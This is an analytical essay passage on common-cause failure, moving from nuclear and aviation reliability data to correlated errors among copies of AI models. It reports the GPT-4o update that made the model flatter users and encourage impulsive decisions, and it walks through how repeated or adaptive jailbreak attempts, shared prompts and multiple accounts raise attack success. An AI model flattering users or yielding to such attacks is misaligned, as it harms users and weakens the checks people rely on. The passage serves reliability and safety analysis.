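A low Q also makes the first failure more informative about the other unit. Suppose Q is 1 in a million and a2 is still 0.02. When A fails, the probability that B will fail rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 50, a 20,000-fold increase. Years of operation without failures can justify a very low Q, but they provide almost no evidence about a2, because a2 is a share of failures and there were none to classify.

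The next table keeps Q at 0.01 and raises a2.

| a2 | Probability that both units fail | Probability that B fails, once A has | Reduction in the risk of total loss from having a second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 34 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.51 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.0090 | 0.90 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | None |

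As a2 approaches 1, the pair becomes no safer than a single unit, and one failure makes the other almost certain. Design errors can produce this extreme. The IAEA notes that if a design contains a fatal error, components of that design in similar use will all fail on a common demand. A shared flaw makes them fail together only if they face the same demand. For some flaws, identical copies of an AI model may belong near the bottom of this table.

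### Measured values

The measured values for most nuclear equipment are near the top of the table. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the NRC, and *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports values based on American plant records from 2006 to 2020. For failures to start in a group of two motor-driven pumps, a2 is 0.0107, so roughly one failure event in 93 disables both pumps.

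The value of a2 depends on the cause of the failure. For the same pumps, it is 0.0152 for design errors, 0.0194 for human errors and 0.0347 for environmental causes such as debris or abnormal temperatures. It is lower for faults inside the component and for a category of other causes, which brings the average down. With Q = 0.01, the probability that the second pump fails, given that the first has failed, would be about 2 percent using the average a2 and over 4 percent using the environmental one.

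In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), who work for an electricity industry research institute and a reactor manufacturer, put a2 at 0.219 for extreme environmental stress, about ten times the general average of 0.0205. One example is debris that enters a plant's water intake and cuts off its cooling water. Because the debris causes the failures, they argue, analysts should model its arrival and then calculate how likely each component is to survive it, rather than treat the failures as random. This seems right, and it applies beyond nuclear plants, because an average over all days understates how likely units are to fail together on the few days when the trigger is present.

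For larger groups, the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* gives figures for four emergency diesel generators, which power a plant's safety systems when the grid fails. In 98.7 percent of events in which a generator stops running, only one is lost. Two are lost in 0.71 percent, three in 0.46 percent and all four in 0.15 percent. The probability of losing all four is about 1 in 22,000, which implies that each generator fails about 3 percent of the time. If the generators failed independently at that rate, all four would fail less than once in a million demands. After one generator has failed, the probability of losing all four rises to about 1 in 590. The beta-factor model treats every shared failure as a loss of all four, which would put the initial probability at about 1 in 2,500, roughly eight times too high.

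These estimates are becoming harder to update because the plants have improved. The database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001, or 33 a year, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, or about three a year. Losses of a whole group fell from five a year to one every two years. Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new method if the data keep becoming sparser. They planned an update during 2026 using records from 2011 to 2025. The NRC has also asked the laboratory to study whether plant experience can provide common-cause values for digital control systems, including redundant software that performs the same function. That study was unfinished when they wrote.

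### How the NRC judges an observed failure

The NRC uses the alpha-factor formulas in its Significance Determination Process, which grades how serious a plant operator's shortcoming was. Inspectors establish what the operator did wrong, and analysts calculate how much this raised the risk of core damage. The result affects oversight and enforcement but doesn't by itself reopen the plant's licence. Still, like anyone deciding whether to reopen an approval, the analysts have to judge the other units after one has failed.

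Operators have worked hard to show that a failure was isolated, usually by testing the remaining units or pointing out that they contain different parts, but the NRC accepts neither as proof.

NRC inspectors define the cause at the level of the process that went wrong. For example, they would write "inadequate test control" rather than name the bearings that the operator had failed to test properly. If a page is missing from an emergency procedure, the NRC expects the operator to replace it, review how the plant controls its procedures, and check a sample of them for other errors, because whatever allowed one page to go missing could have affected others.

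The second failure therefore need not have the same mechanism as the first. Suppose a motor-operated valve fails because someone set its limit switch wrongly, and inspectors trace this to poor control of procedures. Even if the second valve's limit switch is set correctly, the same poor control could have led a mechanic to install that valve's packing badly or tighten it to the wrong torque.

A successful test doesn't remove the concern about the remaining units either. The plant's operating rules require proof that those units work, so it must test them, but NRC analysts don't set their failure probability to zero when they pass. A unit with a conditional failure probability of 3 percent would still pass 97 times in 100. The analysts also have to assess the risk of events in which some equipment worked. If they treated every success as certain, any event that ended without core damage would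 have a calculated risk of zero, and the NRC could learn nothing from near misses.

This reasoning is sound for grading a past shortcoming, which means judging how much danger the operator's conduct created. A successful test deserves more weight when deciding whether the plant can run tomorrow, because it shows that the second unit had not already failed in the way tested. An authority reviewing an approval after a failure usually has to make both judgments.

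### The diesel generator jammed by paint

In one of the NRC's cases, an emergency diesel generator failed to start during a monthly test because paint had stuck two rods in its fuel control mechanism. Workers had painted the generator immediately after the previous successful test, and nobody had checked that it still worked. The plant's other generator had no fresh paint.

The plant's procedures required checks after every kind of maintenance on both generators, and the NRC says the shared cause was the failure to do those checks. This is its reply to the obvious argument for the operator, that the breakdown was random because nobody had painted the other generator and so paint could not have stopped it. The monthly test exposed the fault only by chance. On a different schedule, workers might have painted both generators before anyone tried to start either.

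The operator is right about that particular month, since wet paint on one engine can't jam another. But the NRC is assessing the plant's work practices, and staff who skip the check after painting one generator could easily skip it after painting the next. The clean generator is weak evidence about those practices because it had not yet been through the process that failed.

The NRC had stronger physical evidence of a shared cause at another plant. Operators had to shut down a diesel generator during a 24-hour run because a crack in the flexible rubber coupling between engine and generator was causing severe vibration. They found similar cracks on the other generators and had to declare one more inoperable. The plant had noticed such cracks 20 years earlier, in 1988, but had not recognised them as a sign of deterioration or filed a report. In the NRC's view, the shared cause was the plant's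 failure to identify and correct known problems. The other couplings had not deteriorated enough to fail at the same time, which could again be taken as a sign of independence, but the NRC regards this timing as luck.

The two cases differ greatly in how much an analyst can learn from them about the other generators. In the painting case, the link is a habit that might have caused trouble later, while the cracked couplings were already deteriorating together. Yet the NRC takes its standard alpha factors from tables organised by equipment and type of failure, and those factors do not change when inspectors find cracks elsewhere. An analyst can count the extra generator as failed but has no standard way to account for the cracks in the others.

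### Limits of the method

The NRC acknowledges that its method can either overstate or understate the risk. One reason is that analysts estimate a2 from past events with many different causes and then apply it to a failure with one known cause. They also define a shared cause more narrowly when they estimate a2 than when they decide whether to use it in grading an operator. To estimate a2, they look through past events for a fairly specific shared cause, such as corrosion or vibration, but in grading an operator the cause can be as broad as poor control of procedures. Almost any failure looks shared at that level, and the NRC expects exceptions to be extremely rare.

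The cause-specific values are partly a response to industry complaints about this, but so far they haven't solved the problem. Ma and colleagues note that the database's cause categories often fit poorly with the shortcomings inspectors identify, and that each category mixes data from dissimilar equipment. For now they prefer separate values for pumps, valves, generators and strainers over separate values for each cause.

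Wishart and colleagues point out that the database allows only one cause per failure, although most failures have several. For the damp pump cabinet, a coder could record the humidity, the bad seal or the steam leak, and coders have chosen inconsistently even for the same event. Among failures with an unknown cause, the database lists two common-cause events and about 438 independent failures. This probably reflects how people record events, since investigators may look harder for a cause when two units fail together. About a quarter of the cause-specific entries have an error factor above 20, meaning roughly that the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle value. Wishart and colleagues would treat these entries as undetermined and use expert judgement instead.

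Estimates of common-cause failure also depend on which units are grouped together. NRC models normally link only redundant components within one system. But a careless maintenance department works on the whole plant, so these models miss some of the risk it creates. Other models have overstated the risk between reactors at the same site by applying the ordinary alpha factors to generators at neighbouring reactors. A preliminary NRC review found that only 10 of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 had affected similar equipment at more than one reactor. Until better data arrive, NRC staff recommend cutting the shared factors for these cross-reactor groups to a tenth of their usual value. Strainers that filter river or sea water are more likely to fail together, because ice or marine life can block the intakes of several reactors at once.

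The NRC's main defense of the method is that analysts who left the probability of a common-cause failure unchanged after an observed failure would always underestimate the importance of what the operator did wrong. This is a good argument for raising the estimate for the remaining units, but it doesn't show that the standard alpha factors raise it by the right amount.

### Aviation's yes-or-no criterion

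The FAA has a simpler rule for common causes in airliners already in service. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), one of the Seattle office's qualitative criteria covers any foreseeable single failure, cascade or common-cause scenario that could be catastrophic. If the corrective-action board finds that a problem meets this criterion, the problem counts as an unsafe condition regardless of the risk calculated under TARAM, so no one has to estimate a2.

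This kind of criterion is hard to weaken with an optimistic guess like the one about pilots in the 737 Max analysis, because a board applying the common-cause criterion needs to agree only that the scenario is foreseeable and could be catastrophic. But somebody has to foresee the scenario, and the criterion can't help the board rank several unsafe conditions or decide how quickly airlines must fix each one. The FAA still uses calculated risks for those decisions, and TARAM doesn't explicitly model the likelihood or consequences of a common-cause failure.

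TARAM handles dependence through its conditional probabilities. The National Academies committee accepts that this can work with enough data, but found that the FAA relies mostly on engineering judgement where data are missing. Wrongly assuming independence can cause a large error. If two protective systems each fail 1 time in 100, an analyst who assumes independence will calculate a double failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the second system fails in half the cases where the first does, the true rate is 1 in 200. The committee warns that neglecting known dependencies can lead to an unsafe decision.

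The committee recommended that, within six months of receiving its report, the FAA evaluate and document whether the numerical common-cause analysis used in fields such as nuclear power could apply to aircraft in service. The FAA could conclude that the method was unsuitable. To use it, the FAA would need a database of common-cause events, and the nuclear record suggests that it would get usable values mainly for familiar components with long histories. For a new design with a flaw that has appeared once, the FAA would still have to rely mainly on the yes-or-no criterion.

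## One flaw in every copy of a model

When a motor-driven pump in an American reactor fails to start, its twin also fails in roughly one case out of 93. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so they share any flaw in those weights, but they fail together only if they meet the flaw's trigger together. Ten million sessions can therefore provide more evidence about failure rates than a single test. Software engineers were estimating failure rates for identical copies of flawed programs long before anyone deployed a language model.

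### A fixed flaw and an unpredictable trigger

An ordinary program that gives a wrong answer will give it again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, nevertheless treat software failures as a random process, because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. In their model, a program starts with a finite number of faults, and each fault causes failures at its own rate, which depends on how often inputs trigger it.

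Suppose the calculator that gets one division wrong is used by 10,000 shopkeepers, and that this division makes up one in a million of the sums they do. If each shopkeeper does 5,000 unrelated sums, they will get about 50 wrong answers in total. Although every calculator has the same flaw, these errors will be scattered across the shops as random breakdowns would be, and the Poisson formula will describe them well. This is because one shopkeeper's wrong answer doesn't make the next shopkeeper more likely to type that division.

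Medicines regulators routinely count the failures of identical units. Every tablet of a drug has the same composition, but the patients differ. The HIV drug abacavir causes a dangerous allergic reaction almost only in people with one variant of an immune gene. How often doctors see the reaction depends on how common the variant is among their patients, so a rate from one country can mislead doctors in another. The average rate is of little use to a doctor who has tested a patient for the variant.

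A large fleet of identical copies helps anyone collecting evidence, because rare flaws come to light much sooner. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Someone with a single installation would be very unlikely to find any given one of those faults, but a million copies running around the clock accumulate 5,000 years in just under two days. In a fleet that size, a rare flaw can also cause harm far more often.

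### When past failures predict future ones

This use of statistics requires triggers to arrive independently and future use to resemble past use. Littlewood and Strigini describe their prediction methods as sophisticated extrapolation. To predict failures in service from failures in testing, engineers have to choose test inputs that are statistically representative of real ones. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was, so engineers could not convert one site's failure rate into another's.

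In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that most software does not justify assuming a constant failure probability. One example is a program that adds one to a stored number each time it runs and fails when the number passes its limit. It succeeds 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also object to adding up hours across copies, because running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence about the second hour.

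How much of this applies to an AI model depends on how people use it. Many chat sessions start with a fresh context, so a fault that builds up over thousands of runs has less chance to develop than in a program that stores its state. An assistant that keeps its memory between sessions lacks this protection. The objection about hours is serious for agents, because ten million ten-minute sessions are a poor basis for predicting what an agent will do on the third day of a single task, with a context full of its own earlier work.

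Daniels and Tudor, one of whom works for a company that makes a proof tool, would rely on mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, with testing as a backup. But proof needs an exact specification, and nobody has one for a good answer to an arbitrary question. They also point out that no airliner in passenger service has been damaged beyond repair in a crash because software built to the aviation standard departed from its requirements. The MCAS software on the 737 Max also followed its requirements, but the requirements were flawed. Their examples are good reasons to check the constant-rate assumption for each deployment, but not to reject it everywhere. Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that it may hold for a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs.

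Littlewood and Strigini defend counting but are pessimistic about what it can demonstrate. In their figures from tests of a command and control system, the testers had run the program for 6,380 units of time by the 40th failure and could expect it to run for another 289, on average, before it failed again. By the 130th failure they had run it almost 12 times as long, but the expected interval had grown less than fourfold. Engineers find and fix the common faults early, which leaves the rare ones. At this pace, nobody could show that a critical system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

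### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

N-version programming is meant to guard against faults in any one program. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs all of them on each input and takes the majority's answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and they received answers to their questions only by email, so that nobody would drop a hint in conversation. Each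 program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same flaws from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already come through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Yet on some inputs as many as eight programs failed at once. If all 27 had failed independently on one input in 100, which is more often than any of them actually did, a million inputs would produce an eightfold failure only about once in 5,000 repetitions of the experiment. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the researchers as rejecting independence at the 99 percent confidence level, at least for this problem.

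Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and its design was open to objection. Most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience, and nobody required them to use a particular development method. Two hundred tests might also seem few for safety-critical software, although Knight and Leveson considered that realistic. In a 1990 reply that Daniels and Tudor quote, Knight and Leveson wrote that claims of ultra-high reliability for N-version programming were "unproven hypotheses" until controlled experiments supported them.

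Separately written programs do protect against one another's mistakes, but far less than they would if their failures were independent. Les Hatton, whom Daniels and Tudor also quote, used the same results in 1997 to estimate that a majority vote among three versions would be five to nine times more reliable than a single version. If the versions failed independently, each on one input in 1,000, the vote would be more than 300 times more reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also see clear evidence of some gain over a single version.

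### Why the same inputs defeat different programs

When Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee put this into mathematical form. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on x, if we pick that program at random from all the ones that competent programmers might have written. They called θ the difficulty function, because it is high for inputs that many programmers get wrong. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

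P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two systems failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard, 10 percent of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. The correct figure is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. If one program fails on an input, the input must be hard, so the probability that the other program also fails on it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

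Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, credit this work with explaining why programs that people develop independently need not fail independently. If two teams use different methods, each team has its own difficulty function. The formula then becomes, in Littlewood and Rushby's 2010 draft of the same paper,

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

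where pA and pB are the two programs' failure probabilities and the covariance measures how far the same inputs are hard for both teams. It could even be negative, if the inputs that defeat one method are easy for the other. The pair would then do better than independence.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have lowered the cost of writing code, so people are again experimenting with many versions of a program written from one specification. If the same model writes every version, they may all fail on whatever is hard for that model, and Hatton's modest gain may not hold.

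### When the doubt is about a single fact

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has two systems, each able to shut down the reactor by itself. The main system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 each time the plant needed the system. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that engineers might plausibly have claimed that it had no design faults. Regulators might accept a probability for that claim, say 99 percent, but wouldn't treat it as certain.

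Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning that it may be one that will never fail from a design fault, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex system A fails on a random demand, and let pB now be the probability that the simple system B is imperfect. A double failure requires A to fail on this demand and B to be imperfect. To be cautious, they assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B has a flaw is a single fact that stays the same from one demand to the next, so a failure of A today is no evidence about it. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied after all:

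P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. This multiplication isn't valid for two ordinary programs, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Even with a possibly perfect system, an assessor who is unsure of pA and pB has to consider whether errors in the two estimates would occur together.

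The 1 in 100 for B expresses how unsure the engineers are that the design is sound, and is not a failure rate. If 500 plants install the same design, either all 500 have the flaw or none do. The same goes for a flaw in the weights of an AI model. If the probability of the flaw is 1 percent and there are a million copies, the actual number of flawed copies is either zero or a million, although the expected number is 10,000.

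How much a clean record reduces this kind of doubt depends on how often the trigger occurs. Suppose the flaw would cause a failure in one session per million. If the flaw were present, the probability of ten million clean sessions would be only e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so by Bayes' rule the clean record lowers the probability of the flaw from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2 million. If the trigger occurs only once in a billion sessions, the same record would be 99 percent likely even with the flaw present, and the probability of the flaw stays at almost exactly 1 percent. Ten million clean sessions are therefore strong evidence against flaws that ordinary use would trigger often, but almost no evidence against flaws with rare triggers, which an attacker might search for.

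Littlewood and Rushby say that a claim of perfection rests on extreme simplicity and extensive analysis, so nobody can plausibly make one for a large language model. The claim is more plausible for a simple safeguard placed next to the model, such as a database permission rule. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden deletion in one session per 10,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that the permission rule has a hole. The probability of a forbidden deletion is then at most one in a million per session. This bound holds only if the agent's attempts are independent of whether the hole exists, and a person or an agent that probes for holes would break that assumption.

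### Ten copies and one question

Companies sometimes have several copies of a model answer the same question and take a majority vote, or have one copy check another's work. The copies then face the same input, so a flaw they share can defeat all of them. How much the extra copies are worth depends on r, the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each copy's error has variance σ², the average of n copies has variance

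(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, ask how many independent units would give an average with the same variance. The answer is the effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than two independent ones.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this correlation for four small open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and offered one right and one wrong answer. Each model answered the same 50 questions in separate runs, and the researchers compared where the runs went wrong. The average correlation between two runs of the same model was 0.68. For ten copies,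 the effective number is

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12 ≈ 1.4

so ten copies carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

| Pair of runs | Correlation of errors | Effective number of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral with itself | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| GLM-4 with itself | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 with itself | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 with itself | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Two different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |

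Begin and colleagues also had copies of Llama bet against one another in a simulated prediction market. Ten copies got 67.6 percent of the questions right, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy, a difference within the margin of error. When they varied the number of copies from 5 to 40, the effective number of copies stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

Much of the correlation seems to come from a late stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people prefer. In one family of models, whose developers published versions from before and after this stage, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion weights. These results come from a workshop paper on two-choice questions, which acknowledges that a test of misconceptions may inflate the correlation. The general pattern, that many copies add little extra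 information, is more trustworthy than the figure of 1.4.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an even closer link in a two-step task. The researchers ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results by fixed rules rather than with an AI judge. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions on which at least one failed. If the two fail equally often, then when one fails, the other also fails about 95 percent of the time.

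Some of this link could come from the handoff, since an agent that receives bad work may fail for that reason alone. But the link weakened significantly when the second agent ran on a different model, so the shared model accounts for part of it. A different model from another company did not weaken the link significantly more than one from the same company.

### Models from different developers

Combining models from separate companies may not make their errors independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 already-resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models. The average correlation hardly changed when he left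 out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The models' errors on a given question all contain the same outcome, and that alone makes them correlate. Imagine forecasters who know nothing and scatter their guesses independently around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the questions turn out yes, their errors will correlate at 0.86, which is higher than for any of Spiro's pairs. He compares his results with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but this comparison is informative only if the earlier researchers defined error in the same way. (Begin and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each answer as right or wrong, which gives independent guessers a correlation of zero.)

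Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) have more convincing evidence in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers, it happened 42 percent of the time instead of 13. Some wrong answers are no doubt more plausible than others, but a second model used as a check will miss a shared error whether it comes from a plausible wrong answer or a shared flaw.

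More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be common to all of them. These studies used models that are older or much smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the trend gives no reason to expect the errors of today's models to be more independent.

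Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to screen the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had picked applicants at random. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because even perfect screeners would agree in rejecting some unsuitable applicants. The result still suggests that when one model misjudges an applicant, other models may reject that applicant too.

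### Identical weights, different behaviour

Begin and colleagues measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.83 between the errors that copies of a model made on the same question. If the copies were identical in every respect, the correlation would be 1. They differ because a language model normally picks each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation for Llama fell from 0.85 to 0.54, with accuracy almost unchanged. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70 percent to 62 percent.

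A prompt may cause a failure in only a fraction of runs. Suppose 1 in 100,000 sessions contains a certain trigger, and the model fails in 30 percent of those sessions. The overall failure rate is the product of the two, or 3 in a million. After one failure, another copy that receives the same prompt has a 30 percent chance of failing. If we already knew the overall rate, the failure doesn't change our estimate for a copy with an unrelated prompt, which is still 3 in a million.

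Investigators learn little from rerunning the prompt once and seeing no failure. If the model fails on that prompt 30 percent of the time, ten reruns have a 97 percent chance of reproducing the failure. If it fails 1 percent of the time, ten reruns have only a 10 percent chance, and by the rule of three investigators need about 300 reruns for a 95 percent chance.

A shared flaw can also lie outside the weights. If one hospital gives its agents a faulty instruction, all the agents in that hospital share the flaw, but agents elsewhere do not. A reviewer who blames the weights may reopen the approval of a sound model and leave the faulty instruction in place.

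### Updates and prompts that reach everyone

Counting failures across independent sessions works as long as triggers reach the copies one at a time, but some triggers reach all of them together. For example, every copy of a program that mishandles 29 February reaches that date within a day of the others. An update to an AI model can have a similar effect, since it can put a new flaw into every copy within hours.

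OpenAI had such a case on 25 April 2025, when it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users quickly noticed that the model had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April, and later admitted that the model had also been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The trigger was very common, because a user only had to mention an opinion or a plan.

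OpenAI said publicly that the update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Before the release, the results of its standard tests and of a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and it went ahead. A trial with real users should find a flaw with such a common trigger. This one missed it because many users liked the flattery and didn't rate it as a failure. The flaw then reached many people at once because every copy of the model had the same weights.

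The months of use before 25 April were evidence about an earlier version of the model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want developers to document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer be valid. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly warned that an attempt to fix one software fault may introduce a worse one. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. A developer that updates a model every few weeks has to start that run again after each update.

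A prompt can also bring a trigger to many copies without any change to the model. Someone publishes a useful template for summarising contracts, thousands of people paste it into their own sessions, and one phrase in it happens to trigger a flaw. (Agents that pass messages to one another could spread such a phrase without human help.) The sessions are then no longer separate trials. Suppose that ten million sessions come from only 10,000 templates, each used 1,000 times, and that a template containing the trigger makes a copy fail half the time. When triggers are rare, the correlation between two sessions with the same template is almost equal to this conditional failure probability, so r is about 0.5. Each group of 1,000 sessions has an effective number of

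1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 2

and the ten million sessions carry about as much information as 20,000 independent ones. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5 failures per 10,000 sessions. With independent sessions the bound would have been 3 in ten million, which is 500 times lower.

Reviewers can look for this kind of clustering if they know when the failures happened. For example, two models could each have 365 recorded failures in a year of steady use. The first might have about one failure a day and rarely more than four, while the second has 73 on each of five days and none on the other 360. With Poisson failures, the variance of the daily counts is about equal to their average, as it is for the first model. For the second, the variance is 72 times the average. If each bad day had a single cause, a forecast for the second model would be based on five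 events rather than 365, and the uncertainty in its yearly rate would be about 45 percent rather than 5 percent. Pan and colleagues recommend statistical methods that allow for such clustering.

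## Failures that someone searches for

A flaw with a rare trigger can go undetected even after ten million sessions without a failure. This is tolerable as long as people meet the trigger only by chance, because it then causes few failures. But attackers choose their input, change it after each refusal, and can share whatever works. A failure rate from ordinary use therefore doesn't predict how often a model will fail under attack, and security regulators mostly don't ask for such a rate.

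### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2

Suppose someone wants help that a developer has trained its AI model to refuse. One wording in 50,000 contains a trigger that defeats the training, and the trigger works half the time, so a person who tries wordings at random succeeds once in 100,000 tries. If p is the chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

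If p is 1 in 100,000, the attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries and a 99.995 percent chance in a million. The chance reaches 50 percent after about 69,000 tries and 95 percent after about 300,000, or 3/p, which is the rule of three solved for the number of tries.

After the first success, the attacker reuses the wording, which works half the time on every copy of the model. Although the model has not changed, the probability that an attempt causes a failure rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 because the attempts are no longer random draws.

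How much the attacker gains depends on what causes the 1 in 100,000 failure rate. If no prompt wording is more likely to cause a failure than any other, and the model's random choice of words goes wrong once in 100,000 answers, the attacker still needs about 100,000 tries for the first success and about as many again for the second. One success may be enough if the goal is a single document, such as instructions for a weapon, which can be copied. It doesn't help someone who wants to take over an agent at another company, because that attack has to work on demand.

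Real attackers also learn from earlier attempts. A lock with five ten-digit dials has 100,000 combinations, and a thief who tries them in order may need to try them all. If the lock clicks whenever one dial is right, 50 tries are enough. A refusal can give an attacker similar feedback when it shows that one wording came closer than another. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes automated attacks on the two models with 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three other models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises for a request almost never worked, and attacks that adapted to the model's answers accounted for most of the remaining successes.

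Some of OpenAI's scores account for repeated attempts. In one test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. Another test covers instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, and there the defence's success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of getting through at the old rate and would need about 330 at the new one. That is a large improvement, but a program can make 330 attempts in an afternoon. And if the same few attacks make up the 0.21 percent that get through, an attacker who finds one of them can reuse it.

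Developers can limit the number of tries by closing accounts. If each try has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer detects it and bans the account, an attacker with one account has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding before the ban. With 100 accounts, the chance rises to 63 percent, so a developer that relies on bans also has to recognise when many accounts belong to one attacker.

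Once somebody shares a working prompt, the number of failures depends on how many people use it. If 2,000 people paste it into their sessions, about 1,000 of the next ten million sessions fail. When the developer blocks the prompt, the count drops back to zero, so a yearly average doesn't match the failure rate either while the prompt was circulating or after it was blocked. Success rates under attack also don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test sets are not representative of average traffic.

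### Forecasting the worst query

A developer might still hope to predict from a small test how bad the worst input in a large deployment will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to do this even when the test produces no failures.

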